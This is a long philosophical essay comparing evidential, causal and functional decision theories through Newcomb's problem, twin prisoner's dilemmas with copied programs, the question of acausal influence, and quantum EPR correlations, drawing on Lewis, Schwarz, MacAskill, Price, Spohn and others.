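Lewis would defect even against a perfect replica. His partner will cooperate or defect regardless of what he does, so defecting leaves him better off by t than cooperating would have. If both players reason this way, each gets t, when each could have had M if both had cooperated. Lewis can still say that, given what his partner did, cooperating would have left him with nothing.

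Leslie thinks this argument relies too heavily on the table. He replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to copy whatever he does, occasionally failing. Defecting is still better by t in each column, but it would be foolish to defect for that reason, because the actor will probably respond by defecting. Here the link between the choices is ordinary causation. So the table supports defecting only if the agent's choice of row has no bearing on the column. Lewis could agree but reply that only a causal bearing counts. He and Leslie disagree about that, and the example of the actor doesn't settle it.

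### Two whiteboards

The same effect is possible without a mirror universe. Suppose engineers copy a computer program that reasons, makes choices and wants money only for itself, then run the two copies in sealed simulations light years apart, with nothing random in either. Each copy is in a room with a whiteboard and some markers, and both see exactly the same things. Each can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. No signal can pass between them before both have chosen.

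Suppose one copy wants a lighthouse to appear on the other's whiteboard. It only has to draw one on its own board. It could not make the two boards differ, even if the engineers offered it a fortune. If it closed its eyes and scribbled, or let some long and arbitrary calculation choose the picture, its twin would do the same with the same result. Even a coin toss would come out the same in both rooms, because the simulations contain no real chance. The boards could differ only if something entered from outside, such as the roll of a real die. This correlation would therefore pass Drescher's rehearsal test for Newcomb's problem, which most correlations fail.

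It follows that the twins will never make different choices about the money. Yet a copy that follows CDT still considers cases where their choices differ. If it starts out 99% confident that its twin will defect, it values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, as with Newcomb's boxes. But the copy knows that if it cooperates, it will receive exactly a million dollars. Defenders of acausal influence find it absurd to base a choice on a figure that the copy knows it won't receive. A causalist can answer that the $10,000 is an estimate of what cooperating would bring, given what the twin is probably going to do anyway, and not a prediction of what the copy will receive.

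The copies match less reliably as their rooms become less alike. If one copy wears a red hat and the other a blue one, they may soon draw different pictures, though they could still make the same choice about the money. A lamp that lights up in one room to show that the other copy has already chosen might matter more. The copy that sees it may think it is too late to make any difference and defect, while the copy without a lamp cooperates.

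### Was cooperation ever possible?

Suppose that both copies defect, and a visitor later tells one of them, "If you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated too, and you would have had a million." This looks provable because the copies are identical, but one could prove just as well that the twin would still have defected. The program defects on these inputs as a matter of logic, so supposing that it cooperates means supposing a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Therefore, if we rule out different choices because the copies are identical, it seems we should also rule out joint cooperation because the program defects.

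The objection is right that logic alone can't prove that a program which defects would have done better by cooperating, but it is less of a threat to the evidential claim. Until the program has finished deliberating, it doesn't know what it will do, just as a person may not know whether a long number is prime even though the answer could not have been different. It can be unsure of its own choice but certain that its twin will match it. It then assigns a probability of 100% to its twin cooperating given that it cooperates itself, and 0% given that it defects. EDT requires only these conditional probabilities.

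EDT can advise the copies only if they don't see everything that follows from what they know. The standard theory of probability gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a program that knew its own code and met this standard perfectly would give the act it was not going to choose a probability of zero. Calculating a probability conditional on that act would then require dividing by zero.

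A causalist can also avoid the contradiction by supposing that one computer malfunctions. A stray particle could strike it and make it cooperate while the other computer, light years away, still defects. This scenario is consistent. It is Lewis's small miracle in a different setting, and it supports his answer. Both copies could also cooperate without contradiction if the engineers had copied a slightly different program, but that scenario changes the past. The same program can't run correctly on the same inputs and produce a different choice.

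### One procedure in two places

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, thinks that talk of controlling a twin rests on a mistake about the word "you". If the same mind is running in two places, he sees no further fact that makes one of them really you, and when you act, you act in both. On his view, the same decision procedure governs both copies, without either one influencing the other across space.

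The procedure can be much smaller than a mind. Soares gives the example of two people playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player can be sure of catching something only by hunting a hare. Both choose the stag because they have gone through the same simple reasoning, and we wouldn't say that one of them controlled the other. If they could win a bonus by drawing identical pictures, they would probably fail, since what a person draws depends on many things about her that the other player doesn't share.

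On this view, perfect copies will match in everything, including their drawings, while people who share only a procedure for making one simple kind of choice will match in that choice and little else. The view also limits claims about the past, because a procedure affects only what happens after it runs. It can bear on events before a person's choice only if it also ran earlier, for example in a copy of her or in the reasoning of someone predicting her.

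Much of this may not be a disagreement about facts. Someone who says that she controls her twin and someone who says that one procedure governs them both expect the twins to behave in the same way, and can give them the same advice. They differ over whether "she" refers to the person in one room or to something that both rooms have in common. Soares's wording has the advantage of not suggesting that a force acts between the rooms. But a causalist will say that each computer's behavior is caused by its own circuits, and that a procedure "governs" the computers only in the sense that it describes them both. Soares acknowledges that his description fits some people better than others. Someone who is torn over Newcomb's problem brings her temperament and the arguments she has just heard into the decision, so her procedure is much more specific to her.

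### Functional decision theory

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky built a decision theory around the same picture. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), they propose that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes beliefs and goals as its input and gives an act as its output. She should ask which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. In the notation used for the other theories, with a new symbol † that the philosopher William MacAskill introduced, the value of an act A is

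F(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ † A) × u(A & Sᵢ).

Here P(S † A) is the probability that S would hold if the agent's decision procedure were to output A when faced with this problem. When one of the whiteboard twins supposes that the procedure outputs "cooperate", the twin supposes this for both rooms, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both are computing it. Their example is two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if they are on opposite sides of the globe. On Earth, a common cause might explain this, since both calculators come from the same history of engineering. That would not explain a match between calculators on opposite sides of the universe if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and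 Soares suggest that two species could also converge independently on the same decision theory. They are agnostic about whether functions and computations are real objects.

Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have made no difference to the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a well-known example in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. Whether an agent has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision, so if she follows functional decision theory, she ignores the correlation and smokes. The same agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor works out what she will decide.

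The theory distinguishes a twin's behaviour from a twin's genes, much as Leslie did, and offers a reason for the distinction. The theory then depends on answers to two questions that look easy in the calculator example: what it means to suppose that a function has a different output, and when two systems are computing the same function.

### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

If a procedure outputs "defect" in a certain problem, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. When the agent considers cooperating, she must therefore reason about what would happen if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about whether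 an unproved conjecture is false, although its falsehood may well turn out to be impossible.

Few academic philosophers have found this reassuring. Schwarz refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He observes that in a mathematical proof, people accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition, including a plain contradiction. An agent who reasons like that can conclude that if the procedure's output were "two-box", the opaque box would hold a million dollars, or nothing, or a round square. Her probabilities would also break the usual rules, because she would be certain of the basic laws of arithmetic but not of everything that follows from them. Schwarz also asks what happens to the procedure's outputs in other problems when she supposes a different output in this one. If they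 change too, the theory may recommend an act because a different act would be useful in another problem.

MacAskill (2019) makes a similar complaint about the calculators in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws. Such a world might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

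One might avoid the impossible suppositions by reasoning more as mathematicians do about unproved conjectures. Before the agent decides, she doesn't know her procedure's output, so she could ask what she would expect to find on learning that it was "one-box". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that this brings back the correlations the theory was meant to exclude. If a predictor looks only at whether people have a gene that goes with two-boxing, an agent who learned that her procedure's output was "one-box" would expect not to have the gene, and so would expect the million. She would likewise have a reason not to smoke in the lesion case. The theory would then be a version of EDT. This is a serious dilemma for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the comparison with unproved conjectures supports reasoning under uncertainty, which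 is not what their theory needs.

They object that CDT also involves imagining the impossible, since the agent imagines her body moving differently while her decision procedure stays the same. Schwarz rejects this. He says that when a causalist considers one-boxing, she imagines that her decision procedure has led her to one-box, and she holds the contents of the box fixed.

### Which algorithm is running?

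The second question is when two systems are computing the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be running a different algorithm, which works out the sum and then reverses the sign. Or it might be running the same algorithm, in a country where people use the minus sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we choose to interpret them. If so, it is also indeterminate whether a predictor who simulates an agent is running her algorithm, and functional decision theory has no definite advice for the agent.

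The opposite problem is that there may be too many matches. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states with the algorithm's steps, and a complicated system allows a great many mappings. Lewis had already said that a replica of him could be beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as a complicated enough correspondence linked it to him. In MacAskill's example, some part of the American economy happens to mirror the agent's decision procedure, so supposing that the procedure had a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well.

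The calculator problem mostly doesn't affect the whiteboard twins. Their computers are physically alike, so any interpretation that finds an algorithm in one will find the same algorithm in the other. The problem is more serious for a being whose brain evolved separately from ours, because we would have to choose how to match its states with ours before we could say whether it reasons as we do.

Near matches raise a further difficulty. A good predictor need not run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and who predicts solely from where people come from. On the natural reading of the theory, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should two-box, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecasts. He also imagines a series of cases that starts with something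 like the lesion, which merely produces a correlation, and becomes slightly more complex at each step until it reaches a full predictor. Somewhere along the series, a tiny physical change must switch the theory's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing. EDT avoids both difficulties because only the probability of the match matters under it.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle about people who are exactly alike up to the moment of choice. Suppose such a person defects against me in a prisoner's dilemma. The question is what I have most reason to do, whether or not I know his choice. If I am going to defect too, we seem to share an algorithm, and I should cooperate so that we both do. If I am going to cooperate, we seem not to share one, and I should defect. Deterministic twins with identical inputs can't face this puzzle because they never choose differently, but anyone whose partner is even slightly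 unpredictable might.

### When the agent can see what is in the box

Functional decision theory's most disputed advice is for agents who already know what was predicted. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb there only because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she learns the prediction from a note. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice sets no example. According to both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but according to functional decision theory, she should take the box with the bomb.

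The reasoning is easier to follow if we consider the agent before the prediction is made. If she is disposed to go left, she saves $100 unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of happening and would kill her. The disposition therefore has the better expected outcome as long as she values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill does not dispute that the disposition might be good to have. He objects that the agent can see the bomb, knows what each act will bring, and still chooses the worse outcome. He holds that any plausible decision theory must forbid this.

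Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same kind of choice in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. They would leave the thousand dollars even when they could see the million, arguing that people who would take both boxes almost always find the million-dollar box empty. A defender can likewise say that people who would go left almost never find a bomb. This is a good reason to want, in advance, to be someone who would go left, but it is a weak reason for the one agent who sees the bomb to do so.

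Schwarz gives an example in which functional decision theory seems to serve its followers badly in ordinary circumstances. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having children, and he is miserable. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) notes that he already exists, so he has no children and a better life.

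Schwarz also thinks there is a more ordinary way to get twins to cooperate. In his version of the dilemma, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Now suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. Staying silent leads to a total of two years if the other prisoner is silent and ten if she confesses, while confessing leads to ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so even a causalist would stay silent. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured concern for others for this sort of reason. But this works by changing what the prisoners want, so it doesn't apply to a program at its whiteboard that wants money only for itself.

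## Is the claimed influence causation under another name?

Leslie says he ensures that his double throws a stone, but denies that he causes it. Other defenders speak of influencing or controlling distant agents, or of making their cooperation more likely. We normally use such verbs for causes, and a sceptic can turn this into a dilemma. If the verbs aren't causal here, "her helping makes it more likely that the art lover helps" means only that her helping is a sign that the art lover helps. A barometer needle is an excellent sign of the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. If the verbs are causal, an act here affects someone whom no signal from here can reach, without any mechanism or contact, and physics gives us no reason to believe that this happens. The sceptic suspects that defenders rely on the causal reading to give their argument practical force and on the non-causal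 reading to keep it consistent with physics.

Even people who accept the conclusion can have this worry. In *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a natural scientist who has just decided to one-box describes an inner protest that "correlation doesn't equal causation, time flows linearly, magical thinking is a trap".

Defenders reply that they aren't claiming any causation. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes the cooperating agents as causally disconnected. But a denial doesn't settle much, since people can rely on an idea they officially reject. A more useful test is to take a case where we know all the probabilities and check whether the link behaves as causal links do.

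### A shared temperament

Ruth and Helen are sisters who have never met. They share a temperament, which is cooperative or uncooperative with equal probability. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each sister independently has a 90% chance of acting in line with this temperament. Before either chooses, the probability that Helen will cooperate is 50%.

Now suppose that Ruth sees herself cooperate. The shared temperament is then cooperative with probability 90%, so the probability that Helen cooperates is

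0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If Ruth sees herself defect, the same reasoning gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Her choice therefore has an evidential influence of 64 percentage points on Helen's. Four tests help show whether any of this influence is causal.

If one thing causes another, an outside intervention on the first should make a difference to the second. Suppose an experimenter uses Ruth's hand to press "cooperate". Her act is then no evidence about the temperament, and the probability that Helen cooperates stays at 50%. Similarly, if somebody pushes the barometer's needle, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather, and the weather does not change.

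Ruth can't use her choice to send Helen a signal. Suppose the sisters agree beforehand that Ruth will cooperate if the home team wins a football match and defect if it loses. When Ruth follows this code, her choice depends on the result and no longer on her temperament. Helen still cooperates half the time whoever wins, so she can't learn the result from her own choice.

Causation has a direction. A stone breaks a window, but the breaking window does not throw the stone. The link between the sisters has no such direction, because each sister's cooperation makes the other's more probable. Helen's, for example, raises the probability of Ruth's from 50% to 82%. This is true of probabilities in general: if one event makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. Causation must therefore get its direction from something other than probabilities. Albert thinks it comes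 from records of the past.

*Common cause.* Whether or not Ruth cooperates, Helen cooperates 90% of the time if the temperament is cooperative and 10% of the time if it is uncooperative. So the temperament screens off the correlation, and no correlation remains for an influence between the sisters to explain.

The link isn't causal by any of these tests. The same is true of the whiteboard twins, even though they match perfectly, because a stray particle would change only one twin's choice and the copied program explains the match. So a sceptic who charges that defenders must secretly believe in a force between distant agents is wrong. The complaint about the defenders' verbs is fairer, because "Ruth makes Helen more likely to cooperate" suggests that the 82% would still hold if someone forced Ruth's choice, and it wouldn't.

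### Which figure should Ruth use?

Let the payoffs be Lewis's: a sister gets a million dollars if the other cooperates, and a thousand for defecting herself.

| What Ruth assumes about Helen | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 82% likely to cooperate if Ruth does, 18% if not | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 50% likely to cooperate either way | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 90% likely either way, because Ruth knows that the temperament is cooperative | $900,000 | $901,000 |

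An agent who follows EDT uses the first row, unless she already knows her temperament. A causalist uses one of the others, and defects.

While Ruth deliberates, she isn't watching herself from outside, and no experimenter is moving her hand. A defender of the first row can point out that nobody is forcing her and that her act will come from her temperament, as other people's acts do, so the experiment with the hand doesn't match her situation. A causalist replies, as with the twins, that the 50% is only an estimate of what Helen is going to do anyway.

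They could also disagree about how far deliberation weakens the link. Let a be the probability that Ruth acts in line with the temperament, and b the same probability for Helen. Subtracting the probability that Helen cooperates given Ruth's defection from the probability given her cooperation leaves

(2a − 1)(2b − 1).

When both are 0.9, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When the experimenter moves Ruth's hand, a is one half and the influence is zero. If Ruth thinks so hard that her choice matches her temperament only 60% of the time, while Helen chooses by instinct, the influence is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 points. So Ruth can't rely on the 82% figure, which comes from people who chose without much thought. (Under EDT she should still cooperate, because with these payoffs any influence above a tenth of a point is enough.) If Helen is working through the same arguments, their shared reasoning is another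 common cause, and it may restore some of the correlation that Ruth's thinking removed.

### Causation as advice to a chooser

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, accepts that the influence in some Newcomb problems is causation, and thinks causalists should therefore act on it. Lewis had insisted that nothing should be called "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain what it is rational to believe, and Price likewise insists that nothing should be called "causation" unless knowing about it could constrain what it is rational to do. He proposes that B causally depends on A if an ideally skilled reasoner in the agent's position, deciding whether to bring A about, would give B a different probability conditional on A.

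He supports this by showing how awkwardly Lewis's views on chance fit with Lewis's CDT. Someone is offered a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if she bets on heads and wins, and $50 if she bets on tails and wins. Going by the chances, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. A trustworthy source with a crystal ball then tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. On this evidence, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Lewis thought it an obvious blunder to stick to the chances when one has such information, so it seems that she should bet on tails. But if she also has the option of not betting, the crystal ball's information becomes conditional on one of her acts, betting, and Lewis's CDT doesn't allow her to use probabilities conditional on acts. So she goes back to heads, because of an extra option that she would be foolish to take.

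Lewis called cases involving foreknowledge much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem and said he had no firm views about them. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT on which these cases pose no new threat, arguing that some of the apparent problems are old ones in a new form. So Price's example may not be enough to persuade a causalist to accept his account of causation.

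Price doesn't count every correlation as causation. He would tell Ruth to use the 50%, because she could find out her temperament beforehand, say from a personality test, and then act against it. Price argues that a deliberating agent therefore cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she might have known before deciding. He also suggests checking whether the correlation would persist if a random device picked the act. Ruth's would not, but the correlation in Newcomb's problem would if the predictor were a true seer who could foresee even the device's output. In that case Price recommends one-boxing. We may then say that the choice causes the earlier prediction, or we may keep the ordinary notion of causation and allow that CDT has exceptions, much as Lewis allowed exceptions to the rule that belief should follow chance. Price objects only to keeping the ordinary notion while insisting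 that CDT always holds.

His argument about deliberation seems too quick to be fully convincing, because someone can have a tendency and still be able to defy it. A woman who knows she is stubborn can give way, but she usually won't.

Price's view is also hard to apply to the whiteboard twins. Their choices match however they deliberate, but need not match if a real die determines one twin's act from outside. Price treats a choice guided by a random event as a special case of deliberation, so he expects the deliberation test and the die test to agree, but for the twins they seem not to. If he relies on the deliberation test, his view implies that one twin's choice causes the other's across light years, whereas the die test implies that even perfect copies should defect.

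Lewis and James Joyce start from the facts about causation and use them to determine which probabilities an agent may use. Lewis warned that weighting his dependency hypotheses by their probability *given the act* would bring back the "news-bearing aspect" that he meant to suppress. For Joyce, a case is not a Newcomb problem unless the agent believes that her act will not affect the prediction. A one-boxer who finds the million must therefore admit that she would have found it anyway, and that she gave up a thousand dollars. Price denies this in the case of the seer, where he holds that she would have had only the thousand if she had taken both boxes. The two sides disagree about what would have happened, and the fact that she found the million can't settle that. Price's usage also has a drawback that Joyce's avoids, because people use the word "cause" to pick out processes as well as to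 guide choices. Michael Dummett distinguished these two uses in 1954. He held that a remote cause must begin a process leading to its effect, and used the term "quasi-causation" for a link that could guide action without such a process.

### One-boxing inside causal decision theory

Spohn (2012), who had defended two-boxing since 1976, tries in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* to defend one-boxing without changing what causation means. His new argument depends on separating an act from the decision that produces it, which he illustrates with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this, so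 it seems that you can't genuinely intend to.

Spohn answers that a firm decision made before midnight is a common cause of the scanner's reading and of the drinking. On this view, the *decision* with the best effects is the decision to drink, and once you have made it, you carry it out. Many diagrams of such problems show the act but leave out the decision. In Spohn's version of these diagrams, an arrow appears to run backwards from the drinking to the scanner. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the missing common cause, and denies that it represents backward causation.

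Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision influences the predictor, deciding to one-box causes the million to be there. This is still CDT, because Spohn gives no weight to mere correlations. He thinks a person may rationally smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

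The obvious objection is that Newcomb's agent decides only when she stands in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that she may discover by deliberating that she was committed to one-boxing all along, just as people have beliefs about whether polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

Treutlein lists Spohn's theory among the variants of CDT under which agents should take a twin's likely choice into account. The argument works well for the whiteboard twins if the program was already committed to cooperating when the engineers copied it, because that commitment is a common cause of both choices. The argument is weaker for the reformer and the art lover. No decision of the reformer's, however early in her life, can affect someone outside her causal reach. She and that person may share causes in the very distant past,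 but those causes are not her decisions.

In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn with a proposal he considers more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. He starts with an ordinary causal diagram and adds the agent's non-causal knowledge as "epistemic contours". This too leads to one-boxing. The approach could in principle extend to agents with no causal path between them, since the added links need not stand for causes. But a traditional causalist will then wonder how it differs from EDT, at least where the added knowledge determines the recommendation.

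### Correlations between distant particles

Quantum physics provides a well-tested correlation that an ordinary common cause can't explain. A source sends two particles to devices far apart. Each device has a switch with three settings, and on any setting it displays "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. The devices always agree when they are on the same setting, but only 25% of the time when they are on different settings.

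The natural explanation is that the particles leave the source with matching instructions, such as "yes on 1, yes on 2, no on 3". With three settings and only two possible answers, any set of instructions must give the same answer for at least two settings, so at least one of the three pairs of different settings produces agreement. If the experimenters choose among these pairs at random, and the instructions are independent of their choice, the devices should agree at least a third of the time, but they agree only a quarter of the time. This is a simple case of the theorem that John Bell proved in 1964, and experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions to very high precision.

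Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, use these results against CDT. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who first described an experiment of this type.) They distinguish eight hypotheses about how the correlations arise. They argue that under three of these, CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics, so anyone who gives even a little credence to one of the three has strong reason to reject CDT. All three involve correlation without causation. Ahmed and Caulton concede that CDT faces no such conflict under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

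Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, describes a version of the argument from Ahmed's book. An agent puts the two switches on different settings and then bets on whether the readings will be the same or different. A winning bet pays $2 on "same" and $1 on "different". By the quantum probabilities, "same" is worth 50 cents and "different" 75. According to Ahmed, however, a causalist must treat the two readings as independent, because neither causes the other. Since the devices always agree when they are on the same setting, this implies that fixed instructions determine their readings. The probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of different settings must then add up to at least 1, so at least one pair has a probability of at least a third. For that pair, "same" is worth at least 67 cents and "different" at most 67, so the causalist has no reason to bet on "different", which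 actually does better.

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell’s theorem*, had already noticed the resemblance between CDT and the theories that Bell refuted. On his reading, CDT requires that a complete account K of the relevant causal factors screens off an act A from any outcome O that it can't influence:

P(O | A & K) = P(O | K).

He concluded, more cautiously, that either causal decision theory is wrong or its practical advice depends on which causal account of quantum mechanics one believes, even when the accounts predict the same observations.

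Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reply in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* that a causalist has no reason to accept Ahmed's assumption. On their view, causation matters to CDT as a guide to which things in nature depend on which, and quantum mechanics has shown that some lawlike dependencies may not be causal. They argue that a causalist should use the chances that the experiments support. The choice of a bet is neither a cause nor a sign of the readings, so EDT and CDT give the same advice. Anyone who does accept Ahmed's assumptions about the chances will bet against the evidence whichever decision theory they follow.

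Ahmed anticipated part of this, suggesting that the chances relevant to CDT could vary from one run to the next and need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If every set of instructions produces agreement at least a third of the time, so does any mixture of them. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose the devices were on the same setting, the run is over, and someone offers a bet that the readings agree. Placing the bet has no causal influence on the readings, but it would be strange to conclude that the chance of agreement is still one half. These replies seem to meet the argument, which depends on attributing to causalists a view of chance that they can reject.

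Even if a causalist can use lawlike correlations that aren't causal, such as the quantum ones, she need not accept a defense of cooperation based on the correlation between Ruth and Helen. The quantum correlations remain after one has allowed for every common cause, whereas a shared temperament fully explains why Ruth and Helen tend to match. Ruth's case is like a modest Newcomb problem in which a personality test taken two days earlier determines whether a closed box holds $1,000, and an open box holds $50. If the test is right 60% of the time, one-boxing is worth $600 under EDT and two-boxing $450, but Koberinski and colleagues still two-box because they see no reason to give up the $50.

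According to the no-signalling theorem of quantum mechanics, an experimenter can't send a message by choosing the setting of one device, because the other displays "yes" half the time whatever she chooses. The correlation shows up only when people compare the two records. The devices could still be causally connected. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the choice of measurement on one particle does affect the other, but nobody knows the particles' exact state, and averaging over the possibilities hides the effect. The inability to send a message is therefore weaker evidence against causation than failing the test of intervention.

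The theorem also shows why entanglement would not help the reformer. The experimenter chooses her device's setting, but the setting by itself is no evidence about what the distant device will display. Her device's reading is evidence about that, but she doesn't choose the reading. The reformer needs her own choice to be evidence about what the art lover does. Whether it is depends on how alike they are and how similar their problems are, and it could be just as true in a world without quantum physics.

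## Is evidence about fixed facts a reason to act?

Suppose the reformer's choice is evidence about what the art lover does, and everyone agrees that it is only evidence. A causalist can accept this and still tell her to look after her own cause, because nothing she does will make the art lover more generous. An evidentialist (a supporter of EDT) thinks she would be foolish to ignore the evidence her choice provides.

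### Managing the news

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a choice that gives an agent evidence about her payoff but doesn't affect it. She can take either the left box or the right box. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in each box if it predicted she would take the left one, and $10 in each if it predicted she would take the right one. She is certain that the prediction was correct. Under EDT, taking the left box is worth $100 and taking the right box is worth $10. Under CDT, the two options are worth the same because both boxes hold the same amount, whichever prediction was made.

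As the agent wavers between the boxes, she can reasonably expect more money, then less, then more again. Gallow thinks she is tempted to go left because she mistakes this control over her beliefs for control over the money. He suggests imagining a friend who can see into the boxes. Whether the friend sees $100 in each box or $10 in each, he has no reason to want her to go left. But an evidentialist would pay up to $90 for the left-hand box, and the friend would see her waste the money. Lewis made the same complaint in 1981, when he accused evidentialists of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

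In Newcomb's problem, the friend hopes that she will take both boxes whether he sees the million or an empty box, because either way she gets an extra thousand. She knows this without asking him, and it seems perverse to reject advice that she knows any better-informed friend would give.

However, the same kind of advice would mislead the student who wondered whether to study. A friend who saw his exam result in a crystal ball could tell him, whatever the result, that studying would be wasted effort. The student should still study, because what the friend sees depends on whether he studies. Such advice is decisive only if the facts the friend sees are independent of the choice. A causalist takes this to mean causally independent, as the money in the box is. An evidentialist takes it to mean that the choice is no evidence about those facts, but the choice is evidence about the money. So the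 example of the friend illustrates the causalist view vividly but gives an evidentialist little reason to adopt it.

It does expose an awkward feature of EDT, though. If the friend told the agent what he saw, her choice would stop being evidence about the box, and under EDT she too would take both. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects about $11,000 if she thinks the friend will speak, and $990,000 if she thinks he will stay silent. Under EDT she should therefore pay him hundreds of thousands of dollars not to tell her what is in the box. Under CDT she would never pay for his silence at that stage, since it can't affect what is in the box.

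### Why the one-boxers are richer

Evidentialists can point to the results. Under CDT, an agent who gives a full box a probability of 1% values one-boxing at $10,000, but one-boxers do far better than that on average. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, with the same 99% accurate predictor:

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
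| Take one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The usual taunt against two-boxers is "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Schwarz thinks two-boxing is the rational choice, but he grants that nearly everyone who takes only one box leaves with a million dollars.

Lewis replied that the predictor had set out to reward irrationality. The one-boxers were offered better options, since almost all of them faced a full box and almost all the two-boxers an empty one. Within each column of the table, where people had the same options, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one. Joyce, who has developed this reply at length, holds that only a two-boxer makes the best of the situation she is in.

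The two sides compare different entries in the same table, and evidentialists don't always win more on average. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a woman who bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. Under evidential decision theory, she should back the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she always backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). Someone who ignored the predictor and always backed the Yankees would gain 70 cents a game on average.

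Here the evidentialist does best within each group, among the bets announced as wins and among those announced as losses, yet does worse overall. She can fairly reply that she knew which group she was in each time she bet, whereas nobody at Newcomb's boxes knows which column she is in. But then she can't rely simply on who ends up richer. She has to argue that we should compare people who had the same information, while causalists think we should compare people who had the same options.

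The taunt is also weak because it can be used against any theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that a follower of any decision theory will do worse than others in a situation that rewards people just for following a different one. They also note that a causalist who expects the opaque box to be empty would not pay more than $1,000 to play, so she need not lose anything by playing. It would be more damaging if she paid to play a game she could have refused for nothing, and they set out to find such a game.

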